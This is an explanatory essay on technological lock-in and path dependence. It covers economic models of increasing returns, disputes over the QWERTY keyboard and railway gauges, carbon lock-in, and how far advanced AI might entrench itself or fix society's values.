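# Lock-in and the loss of choice over advanced technology

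## The argument and its terms

Lock-in is a state in which one outcome has become very likely to last and the alternatives very unlikely. Economists adopted the word in the 1980s for technical standards that outlive the reasons for adopting them, such as keyboard layouts and railway gauges. Writers on artificial intelligence now use it for the possibility that whoever holds power when a sufficiently capable technology arrives could fix the direction of society for good. Both literatures contribute to the argument that people should act early against the worst effects of a new technology, while they can still choose differently, even though the evidence at that stage is thin.

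The two-digit year is a small-scale example of lock-in. Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s stored the year as two digits because memory was scarce. Changing the format then would have meant altering a modest number of programs. By the late 1990s the two-digit year was used throughout the software of banks, power companies and government offices. Nobody could be sure what their computers would do on 1 January 2000, so organisations paid programmers to check old code beforehand. The economic historian Paul David (2000) remarked in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that some of this spending, which people were happy to count as productive investment, could equally well count as the deferred cost of decisions they had come to regret.

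### The basic terms

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones, and not only on present conditions. A marble dropped into a bowl settles at the bottom wherever it starts, but one dropped on a ridge between two valleys ends up in one or the other, and a slight wind may decide which. Under David's formal definition, which covers the second marble, a process is path dependent if the long-run distribution of its outcomes changes as a consequence of the process's own history. The definition applies whether the outcome is good or bad, and David complains that his critics keep reading "bad" into it.

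Entrenchment is the growth of a technology's ties to equipment, skills, habits, laws and interests, which makes the technology harder and more expensive to change. Increasing returns often drive entrenchment, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive to new users as more people use it. The window of choice is the period when entrenchment is still slight and people can bring about a different outcome with effort and expense they could bear.

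"Irreversible" is a stronger word than any of these, and writers use it loosely. In one sense every event is irreversible because, as David says, events never "un-happen". It is more useful to call a change irreversible only if no amount of money or effort could restore the state of affairs it ended. If people could restore it, the change is hard to undo, however much money or effort that would take. Neither description fits well when the people in power could undo a change at any time but never will.

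Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is path dependent, entrenched and locked in, but it is not irreversible. Over half of the world's railway routes use 4 feet 8½ inches. According to *Path Dependence*, by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, the engineer George Stephenson knew that width from a tramway serving a few coal mines near Newcastle and kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches, and Puffert thinks gauges throughout the world would have developed differently if they had won. Stephenson's gauge then persisted because new track had to fit the old wheels, new wheels had to fit the old track, and the operators of each new line wanted to exchange traffic with neighbouring lines. Many engineers today would choose a broader gauge if the choice were open, but they do not think the gain is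 worth the cost of conversion.

Still, railways have changed gauge. Britain's Great Western kept its own gauge for over half a century before giving it up in 1892. Spain could convert too, but it has kept its variant because the change would cost an estimated 5 billion dollars. Breaks of gauge inside India and Australia remain "expensive burdens on commerce", according to the publisher's summary of Puffert's *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History*.

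Unlike the gauge, which is entrenched but reversible, some changes are irreversible without ever having been entrenched. The extinction of the North American passenger pigeon is an example. Hunters wiped out the wild flocks in the nineteenth century, and the last captive bird died in 1914. No sum of money will bring the species back. Genetic engineers may one day give a living pigeon some of its traits, but that would make a new animal resembling the old one. The extinction is not entrenched, because nobody profits from it or defends it, and no network of users keeps it in place.

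Whether a loss counts as irreversible also depends on how one describes it. Human extinction would permanently end humanity, but it might not permanently end civilisation on Earth. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that the Earth has left.

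The third test is a constitutional clause that forbids its own amendment. Article 239 of the constitution of Honduras barred presidents from re-election, and Article 374 prohibited any amendment to that ban. In April 2015 the Constitutional Chamber of the country's Supreme Court unanimously held both articles inapplicable. The political scientist Marsteintredet reports that the judges accepted an argument that the ban conflicted with rights protected elsewhere in the constitution and in international treaties. The legal scholar David Landau (2015) writes in *Honduras* that the country went from some of the toughest presidential term limits in the world to none.

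The ban held only as long as judges were unwilling to set it aside. A law meant to last forever depends on future officials wanting to keep it, and in this case they did not. This weakness interests writers on AI. Suppose a ruling group could settle what its successors, police and judges will want, for instance by handing enforcement to AI systems whose aims do not drift. The group could then leave the law open to change and still be confident that nobody would change it. This would be value lock-in, in which the aims of those in power are fixed so that other aims are very unlikely ever to guide society.

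### The dispute over "lock-in"

Economists and AI researchers use "lock-in" differently, and neither group agrees on a single meaning. David uses it to mean that a system has entered a "trapping region", like a marble rolling into a valley, and cannot leave without an outside force or shock. Microwave transmission was one such shock. It arrived in the 1950s and undermined the rules that had governed American telephony, and the break-up of AT&T eventually followed. Because lock-in in David's sense can end, a historical case of escape does not refute it.

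His opponents Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis are two economists who doubt that markets get stuck with bad technologies for long. By David's account, they use the term much more narrowly, for cases where everyone involved knows they would gain by switching, even after paying the full cost, and still doesn't switch. David answers that rational people in that position would already have switched, so the definition covers almost no cases. He seems right about that. Liebowitz and Margolis are also right that once nobody would pay to replace a standard, nobody can profitably correct the mistake. But the cost of switching didn't exist at the beginning, and people with better foresight might have avoided it.

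Recent work on AI has given "lock-in" both looser and stricter meanings. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios of AI catastrophe, uses it for any process by which choices become difficult to reverse once established. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats it as a stricter form of path dependence, in which a past choice puts the alternatives effectively out of reach. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which models how people and AI systems reinforce one another's opinions, defines it as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. A reader who applies evidence from one of these works to another may mistake something difficult to reverse for something impossible to reverse.

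For long-run questions, the most careful definition of lock-in comes from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. The paper defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. Global value lock-in is the special case in which powerful actors might at first have adopted many different values, but later all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any outside it. If such a lock-in eventually ends, it counts only if it lasted at least millions of years. Human extinction also fits the general definition, since it settles nearly every question about humanity's future.

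They chose this wording over an earlier one by the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) of a civilisation whose key aspects are "almost impossible to change". They ask for whom change would be impossible, since it is hard to say whether an AI system built not to want a certain change is able to make it. A definition in terms of probability avoids this problem and also covers rulers who could reform but never will. The authors admit that it does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time, remains open to argument, and is unlikely to change its mind because it has already heard most of the arguments.

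MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows but still finds the word awkward. "Lock-in" suggests a state that can't be escaped, but some of the cases that worry him most could be escaped if those in power wanted to. He argues that defining it as any state that persists with high probability doesn't help much, because a society might keep changing but only within a narrow range of paths, such as an endless cycle of boom and bust. An event can also determine much about the future without holding society in any one state. He asks the reader to imagine that either the United States or China becomes the dominant power after someone builds an AI system that is far more capable than people and reliably does what its makers intend. Government might change dramatically over time in either case, but which country was dominant first could still affect how good the distant future is.

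He adds that there is no sharp line between a lock-in and other events that shape what follows, since "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction have no fixed size. He therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily not have occurred, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and change the expected value of the future. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

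The two definitions cover nearly the same events. With MacAskill's phrase, nobody has to identify the day the chance to choose ended. But using it means losing a short word for the extreme case, on which much of the argument for early action depends.

### The argument in six premises

That argument also relies on two ideas from decision theory: expected value and the distinction between risk and uncertainty. The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A measure that removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident killing a million people saves 1,000 lives in expectation, as many as a measure that prevents an accident that would otherwise certainly kill 1,000. The calculation is straightforward under risk, where the probabilities are known, as when an insurer has records of how often houses burn. Under uncertainty, nobody can measure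 the probabilities. Finnveden and colleagues give at least a 20% probability that a society could be made stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with alien civilisations. They call this a subjective probability, which expresses their confidence in their arguments and isn't based on a record of past cases.

The whole argument runs as follows.

1. Technologies that spread become costly to change.
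2. People often learn of a technology's serious effects only after it has spread.
3. Some of the resulting changes could become permanent.
4. Some of these permanent changes would be catastrophic.
5. A modest probability of catastrophe justifies costly early action.
6. There is early action that keeps more choices open than it closes.

Therefore people should act on the danger before the evidence is complete.

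The first two premises together are known as the Collingridge dilemma. A technology's effects are unknown early on, and by the time they are known, the technology is hard to change. Alone, these premises support only the modest conclusion that some foresight would save money. The possibility of permanence makes mistakes more serious, because the usual remedy of noticing a mistake and paying to correct it would no longer be available.

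The conclusion holds for a particular technology only if all six premises hold for it. The railway gauge became expensive to change and surprised its builders, who did not foresee long-distance traffic, but it was neither permanent nor catastrophic. Many more examples like it would strengthen the first premise but add very little support for the third. MacAskill links the two premises by suggesting that a government that can secure its power for ten years may use that time to secure twenty more, and then forty, until its power becomes permanent. The persistence of gauges and keyboards does not show whether anyone could do this.

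The claims that technologies become difficult to change and that people learn of their effects late are factual, and researchers can test them against the historical record. The claim that some changes could become permanent is also factual, but it is much harder to check because no one can observe a change for long enough to confirm that it is permanent.

The claim about catastrophe depends on both facts and values. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of most of the value the future could have held, so identifying one requires a judgment about what is valuable. Two people could agree on every forecast about an everlasting religious state and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. Finnveden and colleagues say that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe. They also think it might be good to make some basic human rights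 last for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from ever being locked in.

The fifth premise is mainly a value judgement. Evidence can raise or lower the probability of a catastrophe, but it cannot settle how much people ought to give up now to avoid a disaster that will probably never happen. The last premise is mostly a question of fact about policy, but it also involves values. A ban on a technology, for example, preserves the choice of living without it but prevents people from using it while the ban lasts. Whether that leaves more choices open or fewer depends on which ones a person thinks are worth keeping.

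## How a technology becomes entrenched

Economists have a simple model of why a technology becomes hard to change as it spreads. W. Brian Arthur wrote the first version in 1983, and four leading journals turned it down over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's page *W. Brian Arthur*. The Economic Journal published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Economists already knew that when several products each get better or cheaper with use, one of them tends to take the market, but they couldn't tell which one it would be. Arthur modeled the market one buyer at a time, with buyers arriving in random order.

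### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Each user keeps the old equipment until it wears out, then has to pick A or B and stays with it. Half of the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Nobody can predict which sort will come next, so each arrival is like the toss of a coin. Users also care how many people have already adopted each technology. With made-up numbers, the values look like this:

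| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural A-user | 10 + 0.5 for each earlier adopter of A | 7 + 0.5 for each earlier adopter of B |
| Natural B-user | 7 + 0.5 for each earlier adopter of A | 10 + 0.5 for each earlier adopter of B |

The first few users choose the technology they prefer. But suppose A has 20 adopters and B has 12. A user who prefers B would now get 7 + (0.5 × 20) = 17 from A and 10 + (0.5 × 12) = 16 from B, so she chooses A. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* shows that the lead needed to override her preference is the strength of that preference divided by the value each earlier adopter adds, which here is 3 / 0.5 = 6. Once A leads by more than 6, both types of user choose A, every choice extends the lead, and B never gets another user. The same happens in reverse if B leads by more than 6.

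Until then the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival. This can't go on forever, because 13 natural A-users in a row would settle the contest from any position, and an endless series of coin tosses eventually produces a run of 13 heads. The contest usually ends much earlier, after 49 adopters on average if users who are indifferent, at a lead of exactly 6, stick with their favourite. Early luck matters a lot because a lead of 3 gives A a 71% chance of taking the whole market, although three extra users are hardly evidence that A is better.

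In this example A and B are equally good overall, so it makes little difference which one wins. If natural A-users valued A at 13 instead of 10, the average user would be better off if everyone had A. B would then need a lead of more than 12 to win over the natural A-users, while A would still need a lead of more than 6 to win over the natural B-users. This makes A more likely to win in the model, but B still takes the market about 35% of the time.

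With the original numbers, suppose that A has won and a government wants to revive B. A natural B-user needs a subsidy of slightly more than half the lead minus 3 to choose B, which is just over 1 at a lead of 8 and just over 47 at a lead of 100. Subsidizing only natural B-users wouldn't shrink the lead, because natural A-users make up the other half of the arrivals and would keep choosing A. They need slightly more than half the lead plus 3 to switch. The last column below gives the average cost of paying each newcomer just enough to choose B until the lead is back down to 6.

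| A's lead | Subsidy for a natural B-user | Subsidy for a natural A-user | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 7 | 13 | 94.5 |
| 100 | 47 | 53 | 2,514.5 |

A lead of 100 is 12.5 times as large as a lead of 8 but costs about 335 times as much to undo, because the government has to win over more people and pay each of them more. So in this model the government still has a choice just after lock-in, when reviving B is cheap.

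Arthur (1983) discussed the policy implications in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the earlier version of the paper. Small subsidies for the losing technology achieve nothing, while large ones can switch the whole market to it. A government that knows which technology it wants does best to support it at the outset. Arthur admits that governments often don't know, and that trying out many unproven technologies also costs money.

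Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, report that a simulated market usually stays locked in even when the modeller weakens the winner's network effect by orders of magnitude. In the worked example, if the value of each earlier adopter falls a hundredfold, to 0.005, a lead of 1,000 is still worth 5, which is more than the 3 points of natural preference. They argue that escape normally takes a force from outside the market and the technology, such as politics. Their equations show that such a third force can destabilise a settled market, but not how strong it would have to be in any real one.

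### What the model leaves out

Nobody in the model owns A or B, so no firm can cut its price to win early users. Users can't delay their choice or switch later. They know what each technology is worth today but don't try to guess what later users will choose. Arthur expected that adding such guesses would often make lock-in more likely, since a belief that A will win gives people a reason to choose A, even if there is little basis for the belief. If the technologies had owners, a rich firm might buy an early lead for a poor product, or the owner of a better product might borrow enough to overcome a rival's lead.

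Lock-in in this model depends mainly on the assumption that every adopter adds another 0.5, without limit. Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive because engineers use the good dam sites first. If each adopter subtracted 0.5 instead, the leading technology would lose its appeal, newcomers of both types would turn to the one that was behind, and the market would settle near an even split.

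Returns often rise for a time and then level off. Suppose the benefit from earlier adopters stops growing at 2.5, after five of them. Then no natural B-user ever chooses A, since 2.5 can't outweigh their preference of 3 for B, and the two technologies share the market permanently. If the ceiling is 10, reached at 20 adopters, the outcome depends on early adoption. If A gets more than 6 adopters ahead while B is still small, B gains no more adopters. But once both have more than 14, neither can build a large enough lead in benefits to attract the other's natural users. Anyone who claims that a real technology will lock in therefore has to show that the benefit from other adopters is large compared with the differences in people's preferences, and that it keeps growing for long enough.

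### Where the increasing returns come from

The simplest source of entrenchment is learning by use, in which engineers improve the designs that people are already buying. Around 1900 steam, electric and petrol engines were all candidates for the new motor car. Gregory Unruh's *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000), a study of why industrial countries keep burning fossil fuels, reports that petrol had looked the least promising in 1885 because it was noisy, complicated and dangerous. By Arthur's account, petrol gained its decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models happened to be better than the steam cars of the day. Manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol and built it in quantity. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study which concluded that a steam system could weigh about as much as an ordinary car's engine system and cost no more in fuel.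 But that study assessed a design, not a car proven by years of driving, and Arthur himself urges caution about such claims. Petrol was also very cheap at the time because refiners had it left over from making kerosene, an ordinary economic reason for its success that makes the outcome less of an accident.

Network effects can come directly from other users. A telephone is worth more when there are more people to call, and Puffert notes that a railway gains more from a gauge when more of the connecting lines use it. The benefit can also come through a third party. Owners of VHS recorders had no particular need of one another, but they benefited from each other's numbers because video shops came to stock only VHS tapes once the format was ahead of its rival, Betamax.

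Sunk capital is money that nobody can get back. Suppose an old power station makes electricity for 4 cents a unit in fuel and upkeep, or 7 cents if the cost of rebuilding it is included. A new type of station costs 5 cents a unit, including construction. Anyone starting from nothing would choose the new type, but the owner of the old station keeps it running until it wears out. In *Carbon Lock-In*, Seto, Davis and colleagues list large capital costs and long-lived infrastructure among the reasons fossil fuels are so prone to entrenchment. Companies also tend to invest new money where they invested before. Unruh reports that American firms paid for nearly 90% of their investment between 1952 and 1995 out of their own earnings, which naturally went into the things they already made. The historian Thomas Hughes found the same tendency in the papers of Elmer Sperry, who invented a gyrocompass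 for ships. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), Hughes writes that Sperry rarely met an established manufacturer willing to abandon a product line for something unrelated, so he had to set up new firms as well as invent new devices.

A technology also accumulates equipment and skills that are useless without it. The car needed oil, glass, rubber and asphalt industries, and then service stations and motels. The YMCA and the automobile clubs ran technical schools to train mechanics, and universities opened departments of highway engineering. Anyone promoting a rival has to replace all of this or persuade others to do so. OS/2, an operating system that competed with Microsoft's Windows, faced this problem because software firms wrote for Windows. Anyone with a new operating system had to win over both software firms and customers.

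Governments also entrench technologies through laws and standards. Most of the American economy still uses measures inherited from Britain despite repeated official attempts to go metric. Unruh cites air traffic control in the United States as one example of lock-in. The responsible agency spent nearly two decades and more than 41 billion dollars on modernisation and was still relying on designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Bad project management could equally explain this, and Unruh gives no way of telling the two apart. He argues more convincingly that officials who regulate electricity have good reason to prefer equipment they know, because they may lose their jobs over a blackout.

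Finally, people who depend on a technology organise to defend it. In the early days of the car, associations of cement makers, paving-brick makers, rubber firms, road builders and motorists lobbied American officials for roads. The roads brought more drivers, whose fuel taxes paid for more roads. Opponents of such a system usually find it harder to organise, because each of the many people it harms loses only a little, while a few industries would lose a lot if it changed.

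### Momentum and carbon lock-in

Hughes put these mechanisms into a sequence and called the result technological momentum. He studied the growth of electric power between 1880 and 1930 and concluded, in a passage Unruh quotes, that the momentum came at first mostly from manufacturers who had invested in plant and labour. Then colleges taught the new technology, institutes formed to solve its problems, and a growing number of engineers and managers staked their careers on it. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that Hughes saw the course of development as the joint result of social pressures and technical possibilities. In his theory, people can shape a system fairly easily when it is young, but it influences them more as it ages.

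Even so, Hughes thought technology could be tamed. In American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview from the mid-1980s, he describes how Victorian town councils held up electrification in England for many years. Large power systems would have cut across local boundaries, and the British valued their local governments. This is a good example of a society refusing a technology, but one that had barely arrived. It fits the first half of Hughes's theory, that young systems can be changed, but doesn't show how much force it takes to change an old one.

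Unruh argues that fossil fuel technology and the institutions around it have grown together into what he calls a techno-institutional complex. Electricity roughly follows a cycle in which regulators approve new power stations, and the larger system makes electricity cheaper and more reliable. More people then connect to it and inventors find new uses for it, so demand rises and regulators approve more stations. Transport has a similar cycle of roads and drivers. When Unruh wrote, the two sectors each produced about a third of the world's carbon emissions, and governments were subsidising fossil fuels by an estimated 200 billion dollars a year despite what they knew about the climate.

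How much of this is lock-in depends on who is right in an old dispute between engineers and economists. Engineers kept finding ways to save both energy and money. A British government study in 1980 identified affordable measures that would reduce the country's energy intensity by 20%, and in 1990, after those savings had been made, another study found measures that would reduce it by a further 20%. Economists who assume that markets work well reply that such measures must have hidden costs, or firms would already have adopted them. If the economists are right, change may have been slow simply because the alternatives were worse than they looked. Unruh sides with the engineers, but he relies partly on anecdotes and acknowledges that systematic research had not settled the question. He also offers a narrative rather than a formal model, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against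 his account.

Unruh describes carbon lock-in as persistent but not permanent. Gas replaced whale oil and electric light replaced gas, while canals gave way to railways and then lorries. He draws a technology's performance as an S-shaped curve. The improvement from each step in adoption grows at first, then shrinks once the market is nearly full, which resembles the version of Arthur's model with a ceiling. In a later article, Unruh (2002) argues, much as Dolfsma and Leydesdorff do, that escaping lock-in may need forces from outside the system.

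### The choices that remain

Many sociologists and historians of technology dislike describing technologies as entrenched. Researchers in the social shaping of technology, a school named after a 1985 collection edited by Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman, argue that people make choices, though not always consciously, at every stage of a technology's life, including in the design of individual parts. They object to technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own path and society has to adapt. *Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's concept, grants that strong forces steer development, some of them from technology itself, but insists that technology still depends on human choices.

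Societies can keep considerable choice over how they use a technology even after it becomes entrenched. In the 1950s Europeans and Americans both depended on the petrol car, but European governments taxed engine size and their citizens drove small cars, while Americans drove large ones. Many countries put electricity under state ownership, while the United States left it to private companies under close regulation, with much the same generators and wires. The technology did not determine these choices, which affected how much fuel people burned and who made money.

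Still, all these countries kept the car and the grid. Social shaping and entrenchment are compatible if people can change many features of a system but find it very hard to get rid of the system itself. Whether changing features is enough then depends on the source of the harm. A tax may be enough if the harm comes from the size of engines, but years of adjusting engines will leave the problem in place if it comes from burning petrol at all. Small changes can meet resistance too. The United States adopted a speed limit of 55 miles an hour during the oil crises of the 1970s to save fuel, and abolished it in 1995.

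### How far AI fits

AI resembles the older systems most clearly in the money going into it. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites research that found the cost of training the most advanced models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate it would pass a billion dollars by 2027. The paper also cites a McKinsey projection that demand for data centres will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts in 2030, with AI taking around 70% of the capacity. A company that has built a data centre has reason to keep it running as long as the income covers electricity and staff, even if the investment loses money overall.

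Chips go out of date within years, while a power station can run for decades, so a company that wanted to withdraw could do much of it by not buying replacements. The buildings and grid connections last longer, but they would serve other kinds of computing. The spending probably ties the economy more tightly to very large-scale computing than to any one design of AI.

Arthur's model doesn't fit individual AI products well. Firms own them and set their prices. Users can switch suppliers within a month or use several at once, and a chatbot's value to one person doesn't depend much on how many others use it, except where other software works only with that product. A supplier could still gain from learning by use, and Schön and colleagues note that a few models and datasets already dominate the field. But a product that leads today could lose its place without anyone giving up AI.

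AI as a whole seems more likely to become entrenched. A company that has rewritten its procedures around AI and no longer employs the people who did the work before would find it expensive to go back, even if it could switch suppliers quickly. AI has also spread into finance, advertising, commerce, transport and health care, so many organizations may be making such changes at once. People's growing reliance on AI for decisions would make going back harder. It is hard to measure how entrenched AI has become. Schön and colleagues base their account of AI's path dependence on a narrative literature review, with six interviews as illustrations, and much of the case still relies on analogy with older technologies.

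The political mechanisms are at an earlier stage. Laws written for AI are new, and few other laws depend on them yet. But a few AI firms already have a great deal to lose while each member of the public has only a small stake, and the same imbalance helped the road lobby. Expectations also matter. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that the belief that technology drives history has real consequences when influential people hold it. If companies and governments all expect AI to spread whatever they do, each has more reason to adopt it early than to hold out, so AI spreads faster.

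## What history shows about lock-in and reversal

Arthur's model shows that a market can settle on the worse of two technologies. The best-known proposed real-world example is the QWERTY keyboard, but economists have argued since the 1980s over whether it is one.

### The keyboard dispute

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. His machine struck the paper from below, where the typist couldn't see the result. If a typebar jammed, she might type the same letter repeatedly before noticing. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics moved the R to the top row so that salesmen could type the words TYPE WRITER using only that row.

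By David's estimate, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon offered designs that avoided the jams. One of their layouts, the Ideal keyboard, had ten letters in its home row that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY. David attributes this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY layout from the start. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that offices had. Manufacturers adopted QWERTY because they could rearrange their keys cheaply, while typists couldn't easily change their habits.

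David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". He pointed to the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s as a better system. He wrote that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that typists retrained on it would repay the cost of retraining within their first ten days back at full-time work.

Two of David's critics, Liebowitz and Margolis, searched for the Navy's report. Their paper *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's layout. *Typing Errors* (1996), their article for *Reason* magazine, describes a search through several major libraries before a copy turned up at an organisation called Dvorak International, in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse. The article also gives the results of the main trials.

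| Trial | Typists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 14 retrained on Dvorak, 18 given more training on QWERTY | Dvorak group 75% faster after 83 hours; QWERTY group 28% faster |
| Earle Strong for the US government, 1950s | 10 retrained on Dvorak, later compared with 10 on QWERTY | Over 25 four-hour days to regain the old speed, then slower progress than the QWERTY group |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 retrained on Dvorak | 2.6% faster after 104 hours |
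| Oregon State University, 1978 | Retrained on Dvorak | Up to 97.6% of the old speed after 100 hours |

The Navy calculated its results in a way that favored Dvorak. It compared each Dvorak typist's first test with her last, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which left out much of the early improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain almost in half. Nobody recorded how the Navy chose either group, and according to Strong, the experiment was run by Dvorak himself, who owned the patent. David's claim that retraining would pay for itself within ten days is also hard to believe, even when the days are counted from the end of training and not, as Liebowitz and Margolis sometimes misquote him, from the start. If it were true, any employer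 with a typing pool could have earned an enormous return by retraining its typists, yet almost none tried.

Strong's trial had better controls, but it was small and tested only whether the government should retrain people who already typed on QWERTY. It doesn't show which layout would have been better for beginners in the 1890s. Liebowitz and Margolis cite ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6%, while Puffert cites an estimate of about 10% from the design expert Donald Norman. Puffert still accepts that switching would not be worthwhile. With a 10% gain, someone who spent 100 hours retraining would need about 1,000 hours of typing to save that much time. A full-time typist could do that in about six months, but an occasional typist might never do so.

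The two sides also disagree about how QWERTY won. Liebowitz and Margolis show that its early rivals were serious competitors. In February 1889, for example, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. They infer that QWERTY must have won on merit. Puffert objects that they never address David's point about typing lessons. Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but give no evidence that any did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) takes a middle position, concluding that the layout was about as good a solution to a serious but temporary problem as its designers could have managed in 1873.

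Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested for lock-in in the laboratory by having people choose repeatedly between competing platforms. Klein (2009), in *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, quotes their finding that in sixty rounds the players never got stuck on the worse platform, even when it had a large head start. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes their conclusion that the danger lies mainly "in the minds of theorists". But the game was short, so players didn't have years of practice to lose by switching.

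So the keyboard is good evidence that a standard can outlive the reason for its design, but not that a market rejected something much better. Any computer can now switch to Dvorak for free, and few people do it. Habit may be stopping them, or the gain may be too small to matter.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis complained that economists used evidence for weak claims about path dependence to support strong ones, so *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguishes three degrees of it. First-degree path dependence does no harm. For example, a man who once happened to part his hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing. Second-degree path dependence leaves people regretting a choice, but they could not have known better when they made it. In third-degree path dependence, people had a feasible way to recognise and reach a better outcome, then or now,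 but did not take it.

Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate the degrees with video recorders. If VHS and Betamax were equally good, VHS's victory was first-degree. If Betamax turned out to be better only after VHS had won, it was second-degree. If most buyers had preferred Betamax all along but didn't know that the others did too, it was third-degree. They think VHS won because its tapes played for longer, which buyers wanted.

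They count only the third degree as a market failure. For them, proving it requires showing that the better option was knowable and that its benefits exceeded the full cost of switching, including the cost of getting everyone to move together. They doubt that anyone has found such a case.

Britain's small coal wagons come close to passing the test. Puffert reports research by the historian Peter Scott, who estimated that replacing them with larger modern ones would have cut railway operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and the law required the railways to carry them or pay heavy compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The wagons lasted until the government nationalised the railways and the mines after the Second World War. Scott found that few customers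 benefited from the convenience of small deliveries, which another historian, Van Vleck, had cited in defence of the small wagons. Scott did not work out whether changing the law earlier would have been worth the trouble, so even this case may fail the test.

Second-degree cases are enough to support the argument about early action. Liebowitz and Margolis say that such outcomes are not inefficient in any meaningful sense, given what people knew, which is a fair defence of markets. But a society that adopts a harmful technology in good faith still has to pay as much to get rid of it as if it had known about the harm.

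### How the light-water reactor won

The choice of nuclear reactor design may be a mistake of this innocent kind. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that this design dominates although engineers consider it inferior to others. Gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

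Cowan attributes the outcome to an early start. The US Navy needed reactors for submarines and put its effort into light water. During the Cold War the American government wanted to demonstrate a peaceful use of nuclear energy, which, according to Puffert's summary of Cowan, mattered more to it than finding the most efficient design. Engineers adapted the submarine reactor for power stations. They learned more about light water from each new station, which made it the sensible choice for the next buyer. Even France, which had developed its own gas-cooled reactors, turned to light water around 1970.

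Cowan's explanation of why light water reactors spread is stronger than his evidence that they were the wrong choice. He gives engineering reasons why other designs might have been better had they received as much development. Britain kept building gas-cooled reactors for decades, and several were very late and over budget, which is some evidence against that design, though Britain's programme was also much smaller. Nobody in the 1950s could have known which design would eventually be best, so the case does not qualify as third-degree path dependence. It is also a poor example of markets causing lock-in, because governments chose the early winner and were in a hurry.

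### Technologies that societies changed

Other entrenched technologies have gone out of use, or changed in the way that mattered.

| Technology | How long established | What the change took | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | About 50 years when the United States began to restrict it | Nearly 50 more years, ending with Algeria in 2021 | Other ways to make suitable fuel; cars that needed unleaded petrol; blood tests |
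| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Over 50 years when governments agreed to cut them in 1987 | A treaty that governments tightened several times, and money for poorer countries | Substitutes; few producers; measurable damage; limits on trade with outsiders |
| Driving on the left in Sweden | Over 200 years | Four years of preparation and about 600 million kronor | A common date; one authority over the roads; cars already suited to the right |
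| Small coal wagons in Britain | About a century | Nationalisation of railways and mines | A single owner in place of many |

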